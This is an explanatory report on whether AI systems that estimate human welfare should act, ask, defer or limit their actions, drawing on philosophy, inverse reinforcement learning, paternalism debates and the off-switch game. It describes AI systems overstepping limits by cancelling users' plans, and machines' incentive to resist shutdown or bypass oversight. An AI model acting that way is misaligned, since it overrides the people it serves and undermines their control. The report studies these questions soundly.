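# Acting on an inferred estimate of human welfare: when an AI system should defer, ask or limit what it does

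## How a machine estimates welfare, and what it can do with the estimate

Many AI systems estimate what would be good for their users. A music service predicts which song a listener will enjoy, a health app picks when to suggest a walk, and a personal assistant with access to someone's files may work out what that person needs before they ask. In this report, "welfare" and "well-being" both mean how well a person's life goes for that person. A welfare estimate is a system's inference, from data, of how good an outcome would be for someone, with or without a stated uncertainty.

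Suppose an assistant can read its user's sleep tracker, messages and calendar. The tracker shows short nights, the user complains of tiredness in messages, and the calendar lists a dinner, a choir rehearsal and a friend's birthday in one week. The assistant infers that the user would be better off if it cancelled these evening commitments. This may well be right, but it may also rest on one bad fortnight or a misreading of how the user grumbles to friends. The assistant's designers must decide what it may do with such an inference, and their decision depends partly on how the inference works and where it goes wrong.

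### What the estimate is an estimate of

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, and each account makes different data relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

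For a hedonist, the natural data are moods. Psychologists usually collect them by asking people several times a day how they feel, and phone sensors might make those questions unnecessary. The results so far are modest. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, followed 133 adults for 14 days while an app logged their location, calls and screen use. Guessing each person's own average gave a mean error of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale for unpleasant feelings. A model that used the sensor data and the person's earlier reports reduced the error to 0.62. For pleasant feelings the error fell from 0.71 to 0.70, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) used phone and watch data from 245 depressed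 participants. Its models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about momentary states, in people whose data had not been used to train them. Beating chance is a weaker test than beating a person's own average, which is the relevant comparison for an assistant that already knows its user.

Desire theories became popular largely because pleasure is hard to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists turned instead to preferences, which people's choices could reveal, and used them to build utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. But people also want things that do them no good. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a drug gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for itself every morning, and the supply is free and endless. If welfare were simply the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would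 make a person much better off. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a fully informed person would have. Under either change, welfare depends on desires that are harder to infer from a log of clicks or purchases.

Survey answers can cover more aspects of welfare. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that sets standards for official statistics, recommends asking people how they evaluate their lives, what they have been feeling, and whether what they do seems worthwhile. It treats these together as one component of a wider list that also includes income, health, knowledge, safety, environmental quality and social connections. Reaching an overall judgement from such a list requires deciding how much weight each component gets, and the data do not provide those weights. For example, a tired person may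 want to go to choir rehearsal tonight even though they won't enjoy it, and going may mean losing sleep but maintaining a friendship.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) add in *Positive AI* that timing is a problem, because well-being changes slowly while developers adjust AI systems in fast cycles. In practice, then, a system uses a proxy measure, a measurable stand-in for welfare such as a rating, a survey answer or time spent. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), researchers from universities and several leading AI companies, want AI to support human flourishing but warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise.

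### From choices to a utility function

A goal written down by a programmer can leave out something important. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an early proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then have it bring about as many as possible. The easiest way to score well would be to manufacture large numbers of small animatronic figures that imitate happiness, because the goal does not require the faces and voices to belong to people. The alternative is value learning, which means inferring what people want, or what is good for them, from data. The training data may also leave out something that matters, so Soares concludes that a safe system would have to notice such gaps and ask its operators about them.

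The best-known form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would best explain a person's observed behaviour. Some of this work aims only to imitate that behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, describes the larger aim of learning a utility function that a more capable system could then maximise, doing better for people than they could do for themselves. The assistant with the calendar has a small version of this aim, since its user keeps going out when left alone.

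The inference starts from a set of candidate utility functions and a prior belief, which is a probability for each candidate before any behaviour comes in. Next comes a model of how a person with a given utility function behaves. The usual choice treats people as noisily rational: they usually pick the better option, and they err less often when more is at stake. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is

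$$P(a \mid U) = \frac{e^{U(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{U(b)/\tau}}$$

where *U(a)* is the value of the option, the sum runs over all the options, and *τ* is a noise parameter. As *τ* approaches zero the person always chooses the best option; as it grows, the choices become random. (Many papers write *β* for 1/*τ* and call it the rationality parameter.) The last step is Bayes' rule, which turns the prior into an updated belief:

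$$P(U \mid a) \propto P(a \mid U)\,P(U)$$

In a simple example, a person chooses repeatedly between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. One is worth one unit more to this person than the other, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. With *τ* = 1, the person picks the better place about 73 per cent of the time; if the gap were three units, it would be 95 per cent. A first visit to the doughnut shop raises the observer's probability that the person prefers it from 0.50 to 0.73. A visit to the café then lowers the probability to 0.50, and a second visit to the doughnut shop raises it to 0.73 again.

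The exponential formula is the most popular random-choice model for inferring rewards, according to *Human irrationality* (2021). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a decent argument for it, showing that the formula describes a person who does well enough on average without being perfect, and adds no further assumptions about how they choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers, uses the same formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard approach uses one fixed parameter to represent how noisy all that feedback is.

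*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives an example of what such a function leaves out. It can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. An assistant that attaches numbers to calendar entries would miss the same kind of information. If the user values Thursday's dinner because it keeps up a friendship, a lunch might do just as well, but the assistant could not infer that from the numbers.

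### One choice, two readings

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. This is misspecification, an error in a system's assumptions, such as leaving out a bias the person has or something they care about. More data of the same kind will not necessarily correct it.

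Evans and colleagues put the bias into the model. They simulated people who discount the future so steeply at short delays that they would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such a person may set out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, pass a doughnut shop on the way and give in. Given three outings, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café, their program put a probability of 0.59 on the person preferring the café. The simple calculation above, which doesn't account for temptation, puts that probability at 0.27 for the same tally. More observation would make its estimate worse. If the pattern repeated ten times, it would put the odds at about 22,000 to one for doughnuts.

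Human judges seem to reason more like the richer program. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people, in two groups, to rate explanations for two routes a person might take after two earlier outings that suggested they liked the café. One route went past the shop, and the other was longer but avoided it. The judges gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation on the first route and avoided it on the second. But temptation is one of many biases, and accounting for it does not correct for the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that some people are still finding out what they like, such as a user who joined the choir last month, and that the noisy formula does not by itself model this learning. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if the formula cannot explain what people do when their goal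 is known, running it backwards cannot recover the right goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a very clever system could not discover both a person's biases and their goals from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is proved by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.

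The paper shows that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem either. Reversing both halves of a sensible explanation gives a person who wants the exact opposite and plans so as to get the opposite of what they want. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the description is barely longer. Some silly explanations are also simple, such as that the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and so never makes a mistake. A user who goes out four evenings a week may like company and act on it, or may long for an early night and be unable to say no. Watching for another month does not solve the problem in general, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, calls such rival sets of preferences "prediction-identical": one may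 seem less likely at the outset, but no evidence will change their relative odds.

The result has weaknesses. The simplicity of an explanation depends on the programming language used to measure it, and only informal arguments support the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. People also constantly infer each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone does not provide these. That seems right, and it means that every welfare estimate includes a judgement somebody supplied. One natural choice is to trust what people say on reflection about how they want their lives to go. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author calls this a better model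 of human error than most but grants that it could also be wrong.

### A system that infers motives from a screen

People have built such systems anyway. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Stanford University that infers a user's motives from ordinary computer use. It takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and a language model turns them into plain observations. A second model groups each day's observations, looks for tensions and recurring patterns, and writes "insights" about why the user might be behaving this way. It then does the same across days. One observation can support several insights, so an hour of administrative work may count as evidence both of a habit of overcommitting and of procrastination.

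An agent called DAWN picks out tasks where personal help seems worthwhile, retrieves the two most relevant insights for each and proposes actions. It can then carry out the actions, with permission to read and change the user's calendar, local files and Google Drive. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent protects time for learning in an overcommitted student's calendar, which is similar to cancelling someone's evening plans.

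In the main test, 12 people let the system watch their screens for at least four days and then rated 140 proposed actions, half from DAWN and half from an agent that knew only the context of the task. On a seven-point scale for addressing underlying needs, DAWN's proposals averaged 4.60 and the other agent's averaged 3.84. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Nine other people rated DAWN's insights on a scale from −3 to +3 and found them much deeper than the factual statements of an earlier system but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues report that the gap in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine raters the test could have missed a real difference. The study measured how good the proposals looked to their recipients and did not measure whether anyone's life improved.

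In one error, the system detected that a participant's cooking with friends took time from his research and presented this as a problem. He first wondered whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much", then agreed that the two were in tension but rejected the idea that this was a problem. The screenshots showed how he spent his time, but the judgement that research should come first had another source, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Another participant found her insights skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. A third called some insights "dramatized". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the system could state its uncertainty or decline to interpret, but say that methods for this remain an open technical problem.

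### Four things to do with an estimate

An assistant that has concluded its user needs free evenings can respond in four ways. It can act, cancelling the dinner, the rehearsal and the birthday, and perhaps report afterwards. It can seek confirmation, proposing an action and carrying it out only if the person approves; here it would draft the three apologies and wait. It can defer, leaving the decision to the person even when its own estimate favours a different choice, so the calendar stays as it is. Or it can take limited action, proceeding without approval but only within bounds on how large, lasting or unusual the action may be. For example, it might silence notifications after ten o'clock or hold next Tuesday free if nothing is scheduled, but never change an appointment that involves somebody else.

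The four options differ in how much harm a wrong estimate does and who can catch it. If the assistant simply acts, the user discovers the error only after the assistant has sent apologies to the friends. Acting may also draw a charge of paternalism (interference with a person's choice for that person's own good), even if the estimate was right. Asking for confirmation lets the user catch the error first, but it interrupts them, and a tired user's "yes" could itself be a preference or a mistake. Deferring does no harm if the user was right, but it wastes a good estimate if the user was wrong. Limiting action caps the damage from any single step, provided the designer has limited the right things, but small steps can add up. An assistant allowed to free one evening a week could cause its user to lose their place in a choir by spring.

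## Why judging an outcome better does not settle what to do

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use a medical case to explain what deference would mean for an AI system. Allan is bedridden but alert, and his doctor, Betty, is confident that a dose of anaesthetic would help him sleep. The law requires her to ask for his consent first, and she expects him to refuse. If he does, she must accept his decision and may not secretly add the drug to his other medicines, however sure she is that he has chosen badly.

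Betty's belief that Allan would be better off asleep is an evaluation. Whether she should give him the drug also depends on whose decision it is, how she would go about it and what would follow if doctors generally behaved that way. A welfare estimate, however good, is only an evaluation. Programmers who make a system always take the action with the highest estimated welfare add the prescription that the system should bring about whatever is best for the person. They can do this without noticing, because in code it is just an instruction to pick the largest number.

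There are at least four reasons to hesitate before acting on the estimate. Betty might be wrong about the drug. Even if she is right, the decision might be Allan's to make. Making it himself might also be good for him. And if doctors routinely acted on such estimates, patients might start to hide how badly they sleep, which would make the estimates unreliable.

### Error and authority

The most familiar of these worries is error, and either person may be the one who is wrong. Allan may know something about himself that Betty doesn't, or he may misunderstand what the drug does. In another of Critch and Krueger's examples, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient, and her intern knows the patient is severely allergic to it. It is more sensible for the intern to conclude that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy than that she wants to harm the patient, and to ask her. Possible error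 is a good reason to discuss the decision before acting, but that reason gets weaker as the estimate gets better.

Critch and Krueger also mention two rules for when a machine might defer: whenever the person is more likely than the machine to be right, or whenever the person will believe that it should have deferred. The rules give different results when someone is mistaken but still wants to make the decision, perhaps as part of a general policy of keeping humans in control. Under the first rule, a sufficiently accurate machine will stop deferring. The second rule leaves room for the person's authority, but a persuasive machine could act first and then convince the person that it didn't need to defer.

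In his classic statement of that authority, John Stuart Mill held that a society may use power against someone's will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) describes this principle as almost axiomatic in bioethics, so people who want to justify paternalism often start by questioning whether autonomy should always outweigh other principles. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the philosopher Gerald Dworkin among those who have warned that paternalism tends to harm autonomy even while it protects people. On this view, Betty's confidence would not justify giving Allan the drug tonight, even if she is right about the drug and right that he will thank her in the morning.

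The value of choosing for oneself is easy to confuse with the authority to choose. In *Maximising Happiness?*, Frey and Stutzer (1999) count "procedural utility", the value people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result, as part of reported well-being. Stutzer also treats it as a source of well-being in later work. If the calendar assistant cancels its user's dinner, the user gains an early night but loses some control over their own week. That loss belongs in the estimate of their welfare, where a large enough benefit could outweigh it, whereas Mill's principle does not allow this weighing at all. An estimate built from sleep data and mood ratings would probably miss the loss, which would make the assistant more likely to interfere.

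### Happiness as a target

Economists have discussed the worry about spoiled estimates most fully. *Political economy of happiness* (2013) quotes the economist Richard Layard's call for "a revolution in government" that would make happiness the goal of policy. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, argue against this, although they think surveys measure happiness well enough for many purposes, since people who report being happy smile more in company, sleep better and strike their friends and families as happy. They also grant that a happiness total is appealingly democratic because it counts everybody equally, while national income gives more weight to the wishes of people with money to spend.

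Their first difficulty is that people adapt. In one study they cite, average life satisfaction fell when people acquired a moderate disability but had almost fully recovered two years later. After a severe disability, it recovered only partly. Two-thirds or more of the benefit of a higher income wears off within about a year, as people come to want more. Should a court then award less to an accident victim who adapts quickly than to one with the same injury who doesn't? Should materialists, who suffer most from income tax, be exempt from it? We cannot answer these questions from the happiness data. Somebody has to decide how adaptation should count before it is clear what to maximise.

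The next difficulty is who would do the maximising. Frey and Stutzer write the problem down as three functions:

$$H = H(X, Z), \qquad V = V(H, X, Y), \qquad G = G(H, P, I)$$

Here *H* is total happiness, which depends on things the government can influence (*X*) and things it cannot (*Z*), such as people's ages. Votes (*V*) depend on happiness, directly on the government's actions, and on other outside events (*Y*). *G* is what the politicians want, a mixture of the population's happiness, private benefits of power (*P*) and ideological goals (*I*). The government chooses *X* to maximise *G*, provided it gets enough votes to stay in office. If re-election looks safe, it pursues its own mixture of goals. If re-election is in doubt, it pursues votes. It maximises happiness only if what it is pursuing happens to coincide with *H*. A company that sells a welfare-estimating assistant is in a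 similar position, with revenue in place of votes.

Once a number matters politically, people also start to work on the number. Governments have improved their unemployment figures by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. When countries had to keep their budget deficits below three per cent of national income to join the European Monetary Union, many met the limit through what observers called "creative accounting". Happiness would be easier to manipulate, Frey and Stutzer argue, because there are several respectable ways to measure it and a government could pick the most flattering. Citizens who knew that their answers affected policy would have a reason to misreport them. The general rule is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. (Mathematical models of incomplete measures find that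 optimising one can do damage even when nobody cheats.)

The manipulated deficits are documented, but the dishonest survey answers are a prediction, and not a very convincing one for a national survey. One person's answer barely changes a national average, so they have little to gain by lying. The prediction is more plausible for a personal assistant, because it acts on one person's data and that person sees the result. A user who learns that complaining about tiredness gets dinners cancelled may stop complaining, or may complain more when there is a dinner they want to avoid. Either way, their messages become worse evidence of how tired they are.

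Frey and Stutzer want happiness research to inform debate among citizens and politicians. Voters could use a finding about how tobacco taxes affect smokers' well-being, for example, whatever they then decide. They also want researchers to study institutions more than particular interventions, asking how a region's rules for making tax decisions affect satisfaction rather than which tax rates would produce the most of it. They support a national happiness index as a corrective to the fixation on national income, provided it is one indicator among several and nobody tries to maximise it. They oppose maximising happiness partly because it may not be what people ultimately want. People also care about loyalty, responsibility, freedom and personal development, and they should be able to choose how to pursue them.

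An assistant built on this model would only show its user the pattern it had found, perhaps that the worst nights follow choir rehearsals. That is consistent with everything discussed so far, but it assumes that people will use the information sensibly, and there is a good deal of evidence that they often don't.

### The case for stepping in

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, start from that evidence. They call it obviously false that people always choose in their own best interest. In one study they describe, employees brought in their retirement portfolios and compared the expected incomes with those of two unlabelled alternatives, the average and the median of their colleagues' choices. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one, so choosing for themselves had not given most of them a result they especially liked.

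Their more original point is that somebody often has to influence the choice. The order of the food in a company cafeteria affects what people take, and the director could arrange it to make the customers better off, arrange it at random or arrange it to make them as fat as possible. The first option is paternalistic, but hardly anyone would recommend the others. Employers also have to choose a default for pensions. As Thaler and Sunstein put it, "No law of nature says" that an employee who does nothing should save nothing. Fewer employees join a savings plan at first if they have to sign up than if the employer enrols them and lets them opt out. At one company, switching to automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49 to 86 per cent.

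Asking everyone to decide does not avoid the problem either. Requiring employees to choose also influences the result, because it produces more enrolments than an opt-in rule and fewer than automatic enrolment. Many employees would also rather not have to choose. An assistant that seeks confirmation for everything imposes on its user in the same way.

Thaler and Sunstein recommend that a planner choose the default through a cost-benefit study where one is feasible. Otherwise the planner could follow what most people would choose if asked directly, require an explicit choice, or pick the rule from which the fewest people opt out. They suggest requiring a choice when the planner is unsure what would be best. The opt-out test seems the weakest of these, because they explain the power of defaults partly by inertia, and an inert employee would stay in a bad plan as well as a good one. The jump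 from 49 to 86 per cent shows that defaults change behaviour a great deal, but not that the extra savers were better off. Thaler and Sunstein think most were, since most employees eventually join anyway and saving too little is usually worse than saving too much.

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly thinks they do not go far enough. She asks the reader to imagine someone about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Almost everyone would warn him, and would grab his arm if he didn't listen. Letting him drink it out of respect for his decision would, she writes, be "gratuitous cruelty". She argues that many ordinary situations are essentially the same. Most smokers probably wish they did not smoke, but about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite education, high prices and insurance discounts. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants reduce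 their portions, raise compulsory savings and limit personal debt.

Conly's argument depends on there being no natural line between acceptable interventions and the rest. Most people accept seat belt laws for sober, competent adults, and they accept prescription rules even though a patient could read up on a drug and decide alone. People who defend these exceptions usually say that the person is uninformed, incompetent or not acting voluntarily, but each of these is a matter of degree. A motorcyclist who refuses a helmet may know the accident figures but never have pictured life after a head injury, so it is unclear whether he counts as informed. If there is no such line, Conly concludes, the only test left is whether an intervention does more good than harm, including psychological and social harms. She considers nudges "the worst of both worlds", because they manipulate people and still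 let them choose badly. A short summary of her book, *Against autonomy* (2012), challenges Mill to explain why others may stop me from ruining someone else's future but not my own.

This is a serious case, and pointing out that AI systems make errors does not answer it. A system that defers is also responsible for what happens next. Critch and Krueger, who introduced Allan to explain the value of deference, warn in the same passage that too much deference could be catastrophic. If an AI system ran a city's electricity grid and shut it down because one person told it to, many people might suffer or die. Mill would agree about the grid, since the victims would be other people. Conly's smokers are a harder case, because the person who decides is also the person harmed.

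### Replies, and the trouble with "true" preferences

The cafeteria argument applies only to influence that can't be avoided. The director has to arrange the food somehow, and an assistant has to have some default for new invitations, but most of what an assistant might do for its user is avoidable, such as cancelling a dinner the user has already accepted. Even when influence is unavoidable, some kinds leave people more in charge than others. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports at length the view of the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who contrast nudges with rational persuasion. An argument leaves the person in control of their own evaluation, whereas a nudge that exploits a flaw in their reasoning takes some of that control away, even if the outcome is better for them.

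*Against Paternalism* objects to Conly that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as caring about their welfare, which is also Mill's position. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) grants that coercion might be justified when an action threatens someone's health and results only from a mistake in thinking, but it questions who decides what counts as a mistake. Conly says she would only help people reach their own goals, not impose alien values. But if every choice of pleasure over health counts as an error, nobody can knowingly accept a health risk, and the planner has imposed their own values. The system at Stanford that treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research likewise treated a choice about what to value as a mistake, though without coercion.

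Conly's argument also supports paternalism by a parliament more than by an assistant. She wants democratically elected governments to pass paternalistic laws, but she explicitly does not want individuals to interfere in each other's lives. A private assistant that overrules its user looks more like the interfering individual. It could still appeal to the anti-freeze case, where the harm is grave and there is no time to persuade anyone, but very few decisions about a calendar meet those conditions.

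A deeper objection is that what the planner is trying to find may not exist. Paternalists often say that they want to make people better off by their own standards, so they try to work out what someone would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". They argue that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose perfectly consistent choices are distorted by faulty psychology, and that nobody has given a reason to believe that such an agent exists.

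In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back put its median value at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money put it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the gap looks irrational, but it is unclear which price is the mistake. In another study, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. The time of day is a poor reason to choose an unhealthy snack for next week, but that does not mean the workers truly wanted a healthy one.

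To test the idea of purification, Infante and colleagues invent Joe, who takes cake or fruit in the cafeteria depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limits. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that neither is better overall, because the rules of sound reasoning don't determine how to weigh health against pleasure. If so, he might as well follow his inclination and take whichever is at the front, which would not be an error. Joe would then have no true preference between cake and fruit for a cafeteria director to discover and serve.

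Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Customers who choose a more expensive tariff for the same electricity have clearly made one, since price ranks the options objectively and everyone wants to pay less. Choices like the one between cake and fruit have no such ranking. Switching to happiness data doesn't solve the problem, they add, because people's judgements of their own lives also shift with whatever they happen to be thinking about.

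*The econ within or the econ above* disputes this diagnosis and defends purification without an inner agent. It judges rationality by whether a person's attitudes fit together, not by how a hidden reasoner would have reached them. This may well answer the charge of bad psychology, but it is less clear that it helps with Joe, since there can be more than one way to make someone's attitudes fit together, and the planner would still have to pick one. Sugden prefers to abandon welfare as the standard. According to Collins's review of his book *The Community of Advantage*, he wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which asks what arrangements people could agree to.

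### If the estimate were perfect

Suppose Betty knows exactly how good each outcome would be for Allan. Allan still keeps his authority even though she can't be mistaken, because Mill's principle makes no exception for people who are right about what is good for him.

Choosing for oneself still has value, but a perfect estimate would already include whatever Allan loses when someone overrules him, so Betty would need no separate rule to protect that value. The size of that loss depends on the theory of welfare behind the estimate. If Allan never finds out about the drug, a hedonist would say that he has lost nothing by not being asked, while someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself would say that he has lost something.

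A perfect estimate would solve only some of the problems caused by using a measure. An estimate can be perfect when it is made and become less accurate once people learn how it will be used. If it stayed perfect whatever they did, they would gain nothing by misreporting. They might still change how they live, for example by skipping an enjoyable late night to avoid the assistant's reaction. Frey and Stutzer's politicians would still have their own goals, and an exact measure of everyone's happiness would not determine what a court owes to the victim who adapts quickly.

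Sugden questions whether a perfect estimate of welfare is possible. There may be no fact about whether cake or fruit is better for Joe, and the same could be true of resting or seeing friends for an assistant's user who is torn between them.

Most of what remains is a disagreement between Mill and Conly. On Conly's test, a perfect estimate that included every cost of interfering would settle whether to interfere, while on Mill's it would only be very good advice. More data about Allan could not resolve this disagreement, so the designer of an AI system has to take a position on it, deliberately or not.

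### What an AI system should serve

Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims and values, faces a more general form of this choice. A system could follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, or moral values. In Allan's case, these could lead to different actions. His instruction is to give him no anaesthetic. His intention might be narrower, such as staying awake until a visitor has left. If he has accepted sleeping pills in the past, his behaviour may suggest that he would like the drug, and so may a guess at what he would want if he understood it better. If Betty is right, giving him the drug is in his interests.

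Each of these targets has a known weakness. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for and everything he touched turned to gold. Revealed preferences include addictions, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. A well-informed person may still want to harm themselves. Interests avoid these problems, but something can be in a person's interest without anyone being entitled to bring it about, as stealing might be good for the thief. Of the six targets, only moral values can obviously include a rule that Betty must ask first.

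The same problem arises at a larger scale when people disagree about values. Suppose a company were certain that it had found the true moral theory and built it into a system that millions of people use. It would still be imposing that theory on everyone who reasonably rejects it, and being right would not give it the authority to do so. Its position towards the public would be roughly the same as Betty's towards Allan. One response is to look for principles that people with different beliefs could each accept, through a process they consider fair, rather than for the true theory. This fits Frey and Stutzer's preference for better political procedures over a better target.

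Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to do more than follow instructions, but without paternalism. Their model, which they call "scaffolded autonomy", is the good lawyer or doctor, whose client benefits from expert judgement and keeps the final choice. They care about who sets the goal, so they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help bring their everyday actions into line with their own longer-term aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those aims. They think a user who just wants a tool that follows instructions should be able to have one. They also want systems to show their uncertainty, because a system that always seems certain becomes an authority, while one that admits doubt leaves people responsible for their own moral choices.

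This proposal relies heavily on consent, which seems right. If the user has asked the assistant to protect their sleep, hardly anyone would call a reminder about Thursday's rehearsal meddling. The case is harder when the user changes their mind. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that models could learn to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. But they also ask when a system may resist someone for the sake of goals that are only implied, and what should happen if its view of a person's flourishing contradicts the person's own. They leave both questions open, along with who has the standing to define flourishing. AI companies have still had to write working answers into the rules for their chatbots.

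Even a stated goal may not settle what to do. A user who asked in January for more early nights, and in March wants to go to a friend's birthday party, has given the assistant two instructions. Sugden's argument gives a reason to be careful about treating the January request as the real one because it sounds more reflective. The same person made both requests, and may simply now think the party is worth being tired for.

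## The formal argument for asking before acting

A user who wanted early nights in January and a birthday party in March could clear up the confusion in seconds if the assistant asked. The case for asking can be made mathematically, without appealing to courtesy or to anyone's right to decide. If a machine aims only at a person's welfare but is unsure what would serve it, proposing an action and waiting for an answer serves that aim better than acting without asking, provided the person is a good enough judge.

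The argument grew out of a worry that machines might resist being switched off. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might control intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent that, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone.

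### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a machine and a person. The machine can take an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* is positive if the action would leave them better off and negative if worse off. The machine has only a probability for each possible value of *U*. It moves first, and it can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the machine off. Both players' scores equal what the outcome is worth to the person, so their interests never conflict.

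| Machine's move | Payoff if the person would allow the action | Payoff if the person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

"Act" covers every way of bypassing the person, from disabling a switch to cancelling a dinner while the user is asleep. Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the aim was to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, and a model can show that incentive only if it gives the machine this option. The switch need not be literal. For the calendar assistant, a payoff of zero means that the calendar stays as it is. Proposing and waiting is the same as asking for confirmation, though much of this literature calls it "deferring" because the machine accepts whatever the person decides.

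Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth *U*. The gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

where *E* means the average over everything the machine thinks possible. The machine gets *E*[π(*U*)*U*] on average if it waits. If it doesn't, it gets *E*[*U*] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it would pick the larger.

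Suppose the assistant believes that cancelling Thursday's dinner is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and leaving the dinner in place is worth 0. If the user can tell which case it is and answers accordingly, asking yields 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which averages 7. Asking therefore gains 7 − 1 = 6 over cancelling without asking. All of this gain comes from the user stopping harmful cancellations, which would otherwise lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average.

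In this model, a rational person allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, which is always at least as much as acting yields (*U*) and at least as much as switching off yields (0). The same holds on average, so Δ cannot be negative. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being harmful and some to its being beneficial, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. It is better than acting by the average harm it avoids and better than switching off by the average benefit it keeps.

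The proof does not depend on how confident the machine is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60. Booking is worth 10 on average, while asking is worth 18, because Alice would approve with probability 0.6 and the hotel would then be worth 30 on average. If the range runs from −10 to +90 instead, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would want the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average and asking 40.5, so asking is still slightly better.

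### What a question is worth

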